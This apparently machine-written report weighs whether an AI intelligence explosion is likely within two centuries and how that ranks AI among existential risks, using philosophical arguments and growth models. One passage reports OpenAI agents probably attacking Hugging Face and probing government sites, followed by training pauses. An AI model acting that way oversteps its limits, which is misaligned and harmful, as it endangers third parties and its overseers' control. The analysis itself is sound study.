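# Is an AI singularity likely within two centuries, and what does the answer do to the ranking of existential risks?

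## What a singularity is and what the two-century question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and history breaks sharply with the past. Whether it will happen is an open question. Those who expect it disagree about whether people would survive it, and their predicted dates differ by decades. Some doubters think machines will never match the human mind, while others think machines will match it and then keep improving at an ordinary pace. The likelihood of a singularity matters to the study of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because AI's rank among risks such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids depends partly on it.

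### Good's machine and Vinge's date

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

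The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He described four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, brain-computer interfaces, and biological enhancement of the human intellect. To keep the predicted date from receding, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, aR range that has not yet ended. John von Neumann had used the word in a related way decades earlier. A colleague remembered him talking about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge suspected that von Neumann had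 only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

### Three ideas under one word

The word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted its uses into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

One is accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will hold about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and up to 1,024 times that rate add up to 20,460 years. He called the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but he also granted that the curve contains no rupture. Growth stays finite and only looks vertical to people used to today's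 pace.

Vinge's own idea of the singularity was a point beyond which prediction fails. A person must play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. By the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do with the world. Kurzweil disagrees and thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with the outcome depending on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to an expected total of ten, counting itself, and the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the expected number of new improvements grows each round until it reaches some physical limit.

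These ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes that superhuman designers would not change the pace of progress, which contradicts Good, and that we can predict what happens after they arrive, which contradicts Vinge. A smooth historical curve of computing power is therefore poor evidence for an intelligence explosion, even though the two often appear together.

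From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion and the break in history it would cause. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also treats this as the core sense and distinguishes it from a stricter one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Mathematicians use the word for a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite time, and some models of AI progress behave that way. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, was unsure whether anyone working on such models expects the real process to follow them all the way to infinity. An explosion that levels off at a million times the human level would still be a singularity by this report's definition.

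### The other terms, and why definitions move the answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Studies differ on how capable it must be, and Chalmers required only a machine as intelligent as an average human. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Chalmers set the threshold at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A collection of narrower systems might do that without any of them being an AGI.

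An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, with 10% as the threshold in several studies, but the damage need not be permanent. A plague that killed one person in six would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

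Kurzweil's forecasts show how much the predicted date depends on the definition. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which AI can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the Singularity, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By 2035, then, he expects human-level AI but not the Singularity. His 2045 date also can't be applied directly to the singularity as defined here, because he is predicting a merger of people with their technology, and AI systems that improve AI systems without people might arrive earlier, later or never.

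### Three steps from AI to catastrophe

A claim that AI will probably destroy humanity by way of a singularity contains three claims. Human-level AI arrives. An intelligence explosion follows. The result is an existential catastrophe. Each step takes the one before it as given, which makes the second and third conditional probabilities: the chance of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Written with a vertical bar for "given", the whole chain is

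P(arrival) × P(explosion | arrival) × P(catastrophe | explosion).

If the three factors were, purely for illustration, 80%, 50% and 10%, their product would be 4%. The first two multiply to 40%, which is the arrival probability of a singularity, written *p*, provided both steps fall within the stated period. The third is the conditional risk, written *c*. An AI disaster that needs no explosion, such as a war fought with merely competent machines, falls outside *p* × *c* and needs a separate estimate.

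People regularly cite evidence for one step as if it supported another. A record score on a reasoning test is evidence about arrival, but it is little evidence about whether AI research would then speed up without limit, and no evidence about whether the resulting systems would be safe. People can make the same mistake with "recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Ord applies the term even to cases where humans still do almost all the work, and to cases where the gains soon fizzle out. On that definition the loop is already running, since AI systems help write their successors' code, but this does not show that an explosion will follow.

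The third step is also hard to infer from the first two. Kurzweil and Vinge both expected a singularity within decades, so their values of *p* are close. Their values of *c* probably differ widely, because Kurzweil thought that civilisation would remain human and that superhuman minds would appear to ordinary people as their "transcendent servants", while Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities. Good (1959) had earlier written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

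How the second step happens may also change the third. Chalmers doubted that contracts and laws would protect people from superhuman AI, because the gap in power would be enormous. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *When Is “Soon”?* that the size of the gap depends on how the explosion happens. He conceded that if one machine in a basement grew over a weekend until it could take over the world, the customs and contracts that protect older generations from younger ones would be useless. But if civilisation as a whole sped up, so that the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, each generation of minds would be only somewhat stronger than the one before, and Hanson saw no reason why the old arrangements should fail. Whoever is right, a single value of *c* averages over fast and slow explosions, which may differ greatly in danger.

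### Probabilities over time

A forecast of an uncertain date is a curve that shows, for each year, the cumulative probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, and the median date is the year in which it crosses 50%. If the median is 2050, half the probability lies after 2050, and some of that half may be the chance that the event never happens. Readers often misread such a median as "expected in 2050". If a forecaster thinks the event will probably never happen, the curve stays below 50% and there is no median date.

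The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is the same every year, and call it λ. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through 200 years is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself 200 times. For an even chance over two centuries, then:

(1 − λ)²⁰⁰ = 0.5, so λ = 1 − 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.00346, or about 0.35% a year.

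A 0.35% chance each year for 200 years doesn't add up to a 70% chance of a singularity, because one that occurs in year 30 can't occur again in year 31. The table shows the total probability for various constant annual hazards.

| Hazard per year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.35% | 3.4% | 16% | 29% | 50% |
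| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

An even chance over two centuries is thus a far weaker claim than "AGI this decade". It requires only a 3.4% chance in the first ten years, so someone who is 95% sure the event won't happen by the mid-2030s can still accept it. An even chance within ten years requires a hazard of 6.7% a year, nearly twenty times as high. If that rate persisted, the chance of two centuries passing without the event would be about one in a million.

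By the same arithmetic, a failed prediction is evidence against a high annual hazard but only slight evidence against a low one. Good gave better-than-even odds of an ultraintelligent machine between 1965 and 2000, which correspond to a hazard of at least 2% a year. If the hazard had stayed at exactly 2%, the chance of still having no such machine in 2026 would be about 30%. At 0.35% a year, it would be 81%.

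Real hazards are rarely constant, though, and the two-century figure doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. Someone might give 50% to the view that an explosion is impossible in principle, and otherwise give it a 5% chance each year. Over 200 years, this person's total is also almost exactly 50%. But the chance in the first decade is 20%, about six times what a constant hazard with the same total implies. As years pass without a singularity, this person also grows more confident that it cannot happen, so the annual hazard falls from 2.5% at the start to about 0.36% after fifty years. Two people can therefore agree on *p* for the next two centuries and have good reason to disagree about what to do before 2036.

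### Why two hundred years

Hanson argued that saying something will happen "soon" is uninformative unless we name the other process it has to be faster than. The same objection applies to any choice of period. A comparison of existential risks involves two such processes, which run at very different speeds.

A two-century window leaves time for AI to develop by slow routes. If present methods are a dead end, researchers might still find better algorithms in the 2080s, or copy the workings of a human brain into software once neuroscience and scanning allow it. Chalmers thought most neuroscientists would find Kurzweil's dates for this too early. A ten-year window excludes these routes, so it in effect covers only whether current systems are close to a singularity. Two centuries allow for several failures and fresh starts, which is why Chalmers could call his own "within centuries" conservative.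 However, his claim exempts cases where a disaster or a decision to stop gets in the way. The *p* of the two-century question has no such exemption, so the chance of a nuclear war that sets technology back by 300 years lowers it.

The other process is the slow accumulation of natural risk. A disaster with a hazard of one in a million a year, a figure chosen only for round numbers, has a probability of one in 200,000 over five years and one in 5,000 over two centuries. The first is tiny next to almost any estimate for AI, while the second is still small but large enough to compare with the other risks. For rare hazards that stay constant, a longer period multiplies every probability by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. The probability of a singularity may instead stay close to zero for decades and then climb steeply, or it may climb immediately and stop at 100% while the cumulative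 risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes keeps growing. Its rank relative to the natural dangers can therefore depend on the length of the period.

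## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long, and academic philosophers largely ignored it for more than forty years. In 2010 Chalmers restated it with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published a symposium of 26 responses. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about fifteen that favoured the idea or were at least sympathetic to it, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it.

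### Three premises and their time scales

The argument distinguishes three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together the premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Disasters and decisions to stop count as defeaters, but inability does not, because if nobody is capable of building AI+, premise 2 is false. Without this restriction, the argument would reduce to the trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless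 something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Because the time each step takes adds up, he allowed an extra century or so for the conclusion. If AI came in 2180 and the two later steps took thirty years each, AI++ would arrive in 2240, fourteen years after the end of a two-century window starting in 2026. His conclusion could therefore be true even if no singularity happens within 200 years.

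### Whether machines can reach the human level

The main support for premise 1 is the possibility of brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that follow physical laws. He argued that people will in time be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like a human would be AI.

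The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose all denied, for different reasons, that a computer program could do what the human mind does. Chalmers replied that his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers might build devices that use the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He did not rule out a strong form of dualism, in which nonphysical processes steer the brain and nobody can copy them, but he saw little evidence for it.

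In the symposium, Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered with a rough timetable that allows until the end of this century for individual cells and their connections, another century for the rest of the relevant structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He meant this as a cautious estimate and called it "seat-of-the-pants". It is a fair defence of "within centuries", but it runs to about 2300, so it does not support the claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2226.

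Chalmers's other argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks the question lives on such a planet, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Chalmers thought that intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, was some evidence that it isn't very hard. But he conceded enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary and rely mainly on emulation to support premise 1.

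### The step beyond the human level

Chalmers based premise 2 on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, a better version of the method will soon produce AI+. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because although it creates human-level intelligence all the time, nobody knows how to improve it to get geniuses. Machine learning does seem extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

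Brain emulation is not an extendible method. A perfect copy of a brain is about as intelligent as the original, and copying it more accurately would not make it more intelligent. The case for premise 1 therefore relies on the route to AI that least supports premise 2. Chalmers answered that emulated people could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and could help researchers find another method that is extendible. That seems plausible, but it adds a step that might take a long time. The difficulty mostly disappears if AI comes from machine learning, the source of today's leading systems.

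A critic could also argue that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit of what is possible, so no method can go further. Chalmers thought it unlikely that evolution had recently happened to stop at that limit. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected in the symposium that no method can be extended forever. He was probably right, but premise 2 is the least demanding of the three premises. Chalmers pointed out that it requires only a small extension, from the level of an ordinary person to just above the level of the most intelligent.

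### Whether each generation can improve the next

Premise 3 contains Good's feedback loop. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. This argument assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

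He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows that case and three others, all starting with a 10% gain.

| Gain in each later generation | Where intelligence ends up |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | No limit; 100 times the start after 49 generations |
| 2% smaller than the gain before | About 130 times the start |
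| 5% smaller than the gain before | About 7 times the start |
| Half the gain before | About 1.2 times the start |

If superintelligence requires 100 times the starting level, the second case reaches it after about 144 generations and the third never does. The outcome depends on a small difference in how quickly the gains shrink, and we cannot learn the actual rate by reflecting on the concept of intelligence.

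Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for proportionality. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In his reply to the symposium, he also passed on a parody of Good's argument from an audience member at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. The superteacher trains even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Chalmers thought the parody probably fails because the limits of pupils' brains lead to diminishing returns, and that AI design may differ. The parody still shows that an argument of this form works only where the gains don't diminish in this way.

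Some commentators doubted that "intelligence" names a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. Chalmers had anticipated this objection with a version of the argument that doesn't use the word. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, as programming would if better programmers could write systems that program better still. An explosion confined to programming wouldn't be much of a singularity, but other abilities will explode too if they rise along with programming. Whether they do is an open question for each ability. Skill in calculation might rise with programming, for example, while wisdom lags behind.

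Robin Hanson accepted the conclusion but objected that the argument adds little to it. He argued that civilisation's mental abilities have grown greatly over the last 100,000 years and average IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade, so extending these trends predicts superintelligence without a theory of machines that design machines. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. Culture took 100,000 years to produce a gap like the one between humans and mice, and he saw no argument for why it should now take a few centuries. Hanson's precedent was that growth had sped up sharply with farming and again with industry. But even if he is right about the trend, general progress that ends in superintelligence is a different event from an explosion driven by AI that improves AI, so his objection barely changes *p*.

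### Reasons to expect improvement to slow

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument depends on it. Thorstad (2024) focuses on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity.

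Thorstad argues that a period of rapid growth, even a long one, is weak evidence that growth will stay rapid through several more tenfold increases. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume even faster, hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. World population once seemed to grow this way. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population on 13 November 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

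Thorstad concluded that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and that it needs extraordinary evidence. His 2022 working paper recommended "very low credence" until such evidence appears, and the published version changed this to "low credence". Someone who finds Good's reasoning natural won't start with such a low prior, so this part of Thorstad's case mainly settles who has to produce evidence. The other parts give reasons to expect a slowdown.

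One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going grew eighteenfold. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems themselves. This is strong evidence that constant effort does not produce constant progress. But Moore's law continued through those decades because research effort grew along with the difficulty. In an intelligence explosion, every improvement in AI would increase the supply of research effort, so the fishing analogy leaves open whether effort or difficulty would grow faster. Researchers try to answer that with formal estimates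 of the returns to research.

Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt a sudden explosion. If one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. Research needs chips, factories and electricity as well as ideas, and any one of these can hold up the others. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end for a related reason, once developers can no longer shorten the time each generation of AI takes. These arguments count heavily against an explosion over a weekend but less against one within two centuries. A five-year delay for a new factory hardly matters on that timescale, and a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of research into a decade.

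Hardware also faces physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and chips overheat if too much energy flows through them. Chalmers had agreed that physics sets a ceiling but saw little reason to think that human brains are near it. His view is compatible with Thorstad's claim that growth slows as engineers work around one limit after another, wherever the final ceiling lies.

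Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and thought in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. Later measurements bear on that challenge.

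The straight lines depend on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. The relevant measure for premise 3 is the ability to do AI research, and performance at board games is a poor guide to that ability.

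Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines his opponents' positive evidence. He makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

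Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more detailed argument. On his account, the speed at which machine intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in step with intelligence *I* while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*.

If recalcitrance also falls as 1/*I*, growth is hyperbolic:

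d*I*/d*t* = *kI*².

To justify assuming that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposed that machine capacity had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that effort had not been constant, since chip research had risen eighteenfold, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence. With both corrections, recalcitrance seems to have risen, which undermines Bostrom's evidence for hyperbolic growth. But this doesn't show that growth will be slow after AI systems take over the research, because the data don't cover such a period.

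In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad and other sceptics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They support the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. These replies answer those who dismiss the whole subject, but they are less useful for estimating *p*, because a burst of progress could be dangerous and still stop well short of superintelligence.

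A disagreement in an online exchange about the paper may matter more than any of Thorstad's analogies. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that makes copies of Ava, a talented researcher. He thought *n* copies would contribute about *n* times as much as she does, and perhaps more than *n* new employees, because a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" because they would all have the same blind spots. If the commenter is right, a million copies of an AI researcher would contribute far less than a million different researchers, and the feedback loop would be correspondingly weaker.

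### Defeaters as a probability

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ absent defeaters, so *p* also has to account for the chance that a defeater occurs. He divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and failures of motivation. People might lose interest in building AI or prevent others from building it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realise that a more intelligent successor is not in their interests. Chalmers considered failures of motivation the most likely obstacle. Thorstad counts resource shortages against premise 3, so an estimate of *p* should include them either there or among the defeaters, but not in both places.

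The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in the symposium that a defeater is predictable. Bostrom had suggested that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of worlds like ours, most minds like ours are simulated. Prinz added that our simulators would probably destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatens them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unwatched, like a program scientists leave on overnight, and that simulators would have little to fear from unwatched simulations. Prinz also mentioned much more ordinary defeaters, namely disease, environmental destruction and weapons, and Chalmers answered only that his claim included the words "absent defeaters".

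A lasting defeater and a singularity are in a race, because whichever comes first can rule out the other. Let λ be the annual chance of a singularity and *h* the annual chance of an event that rules one out for the rest of the period, and suppose both stay constant. Then

*p* = λ/(λ + *h*) × [1 − (1 − λ − *h*)²⁰⁰].

The first factor is the chance that the singularity comes before the defeater, given that one of them happens. The second is the chance that one of them happens within 200 years.

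| Annual chance of a singularity | *p* with no defeater | *p* if *h* = 0.1% | *p* if *h* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 50% | 46% | 34% |
| 1% | 87% | 81% | 63% |
| 6.7% | over 99.99% | 99% | 93% |

The defeater rates are only illustrations. Defeaters matter more the later the singularity arrives, because they have more time to occur. Someone who expects it within a decade or two can almost ignore them, but predicting it for the twenty-second century requires estimating the chance that technological civilisation survives the twenty-first.

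### Slowing down and stopping for good

Events in 2026 give some idea of what deliberate prevention looks like. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), a large group of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models until it is confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the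 industry to coordinate its pace.

Pauses of this length barely change *p* over two centuries. If all progress towards a singularity stopped everywhere for ten years and then resumed as before, *p* would fall from 50% to 49% with an annual chance of 0.35%, and from 87% to 85% with an annual chance of 1%. Even a fifty-year halt would leave *p* at 41% in the first case and 78% in the second. A few years could matter a great deal for safety if researchers used them to learn how to control more capable systems, but that would lower the conditional risk *c* rather than *p*.

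A halt has to last to lower *p* by much, and small annual chances of failure add up. A ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year has only a 13% chance of surviving 200 years. For a 90% chance of survival, the annual risk of collapse has to stay below about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. If any of ten countries could break the ban independently, each country's annual risk of doing so would have to be about a tenth of that. The ban would also have to outlast changes of government, wars and any fall in the cost of building AI.

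Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try, because a foreign power would then probably get there first. President Trump took much the same position in September 2026, when he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

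The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving the job of enforcement to an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would detect and stop attempts to build anything more intelligent. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more advanced system without such restraints. A worldwide project far larger than all its rivals might avoid this problem, but he wasn't sure the necessary coordination was feasible. A permanent halt by agreement thus seems unlikely, but an estimate of *p* should still account for it.

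### Where the weight of the argument falls

Premise 2 is hard to reject for anyone who accepts premise 1 and expects AI to come from machine learning. The disagreement is mostly about premise 3 and defeaters. Suppose that, over the two centuries, two people both give 90% to premise 1, 90% to premise 2 and 80% to the absence of a lasting defeater. One believes in something like the proportionality thesis, gives premise 3 90% and arrives at a *p* of 58%. The other agrees with Thorstad, gives premise 3 30% and arrives at 19%.

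The philosophical literature doesn't rule out either figure. In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six arguments that a singularity is possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six and reached similar conclusions, but put more weight on "likely to happen". Chalmers gave a probability only for human-level AI and claimed only a prima facie case for the explosion itself. Thorstad reported a "low credence" without giving a percentage. Turning these positions into a number requires finding out how quickly the gains from AI research shrink when AI does the research.

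## Mathematical models of AI improving AI and of economic growth

Economists and AI researchers have put Good's feedback loop into equations. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, set to 1 at the moment when AI systems take over AI research. The simplest equation with feedback is

d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^(1+ε).

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *g* is its growth rate at the start, and ε (epsilon) measures the feedback. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate at any later level, *gA*^ε. If ε is negative, this rate falls as *A* rises. If ε is zero, it stays at *g* and *A* grows exponentially. If ε is positive, it increases as *A* rises. Bostrom's exponential and hyperbolic equations are the cases ε = 0 and ε = 1.

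### When the equation reaches infinity

A small step d*A* takes d*A*/(*gA*^(1+ε)) years. Adding up all the steps from 1 to *A* gives the time needed to reach any level:

*t* = (1 − *A*^(−ε)) / (ε*g*).

When ε is positive, *A*^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as *A* grows, so the time needed to reach any given *A* never exceeds 1/(ε*g*), the point at which *A* becomes infinite. With *g* = 0.5 a year, this takes 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 years if ε = 0.2 and 100 years if ε = 0.02.

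| ε | First doubling | *A* after 5 years | *A* after 9 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.49 years | 8 | 25 | never |
| 0 | 1.39 years | 12 | 90 | never |
| 0.02 | 1.38 years | 13 | 112 | 100 years |
| 0.2 | 1.29 years | 32 | 100,000 | 10 years |

No real system reaches infinity, because chips, energy and the possible improvements to a program all run out. In practice, the sign of ε matters less than the last column suggests, because the important quantity is how high *A* climbs before something stops it. A thousandfold rise takes 7.5 years with ε = 0.2, 14 years with ε = 0 and 30 years with ε = −0.2. Even with a falling growth rate, *A* can therefore rise a great deal in two centuries if growth starts fast and meets no ceiling, though it looks less and less like an explosion as it slows.

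The starting rate *g* and the feedback ε are easy to confuse. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates them in a similar model, where more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. Progress can therefore be rapid without self-amplification, and a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. The paper also considers several developers. If they share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single company is, so a company that measures only its own loop could miss the change.

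### Returns to research

Recent models take ε from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers produce new ideas, but they partly duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In symbols,

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^*s* *A*^(1−β),

where *L* is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant, *s* is the return to adding researchers at the same time, and β is the speed at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises.

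However, AI researchers are software, so their number can grow. If *A* measures how efficiently programs use computing power, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ord shows that making *L* proportional to *A* turns Jones's equation into the simple equation, with ε = *s* − β. The ratio *r* = *s*/β is the returns to research, the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research input. ε is positive when *r* is above 1 and negative when *r* is below 1.

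Past data can give an estimate of *r*. When *A* grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so *s* times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of *A*. *r* is therefore the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the efficiency of AI software triples in a year while research effort grows ninefold, *r* is one half.

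In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate *r* from the figures they could find. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an *r* of 1, the critical value. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold efficiency gains a year, and another of 2.5-fold gains a year for the main training stage of large models. With the same growth in staff and chips, these give an *r* of 2.1 and 0.83 respectively.

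Formal estimates vary about as widely. Chan and colleagues, in a working paper for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (2026), use central values of *s* = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make *r* about 1.39 and ε 0.39. They also cite a 90% credible interval for *r* of 0.727 to 2.094. At the low end the feedback loop fades, and at the high end each doubling of research effort brings more than two doublings of efficiency.

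The central value for *s* is odd, because an *s* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, and Jones assumed the opposite. Only the ratio of *s* to β can be inferred from steady growth, so the separate values of *s* and β rest on weaker evidence. If *s* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, ε would be 0.28 instead of 0.39 and the blow-up would come about 40% later. The bigger worry is that nearly all the data are about human researchers, who differ from one another far more than copies of one AI system do.

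### Dates as a probability distribution

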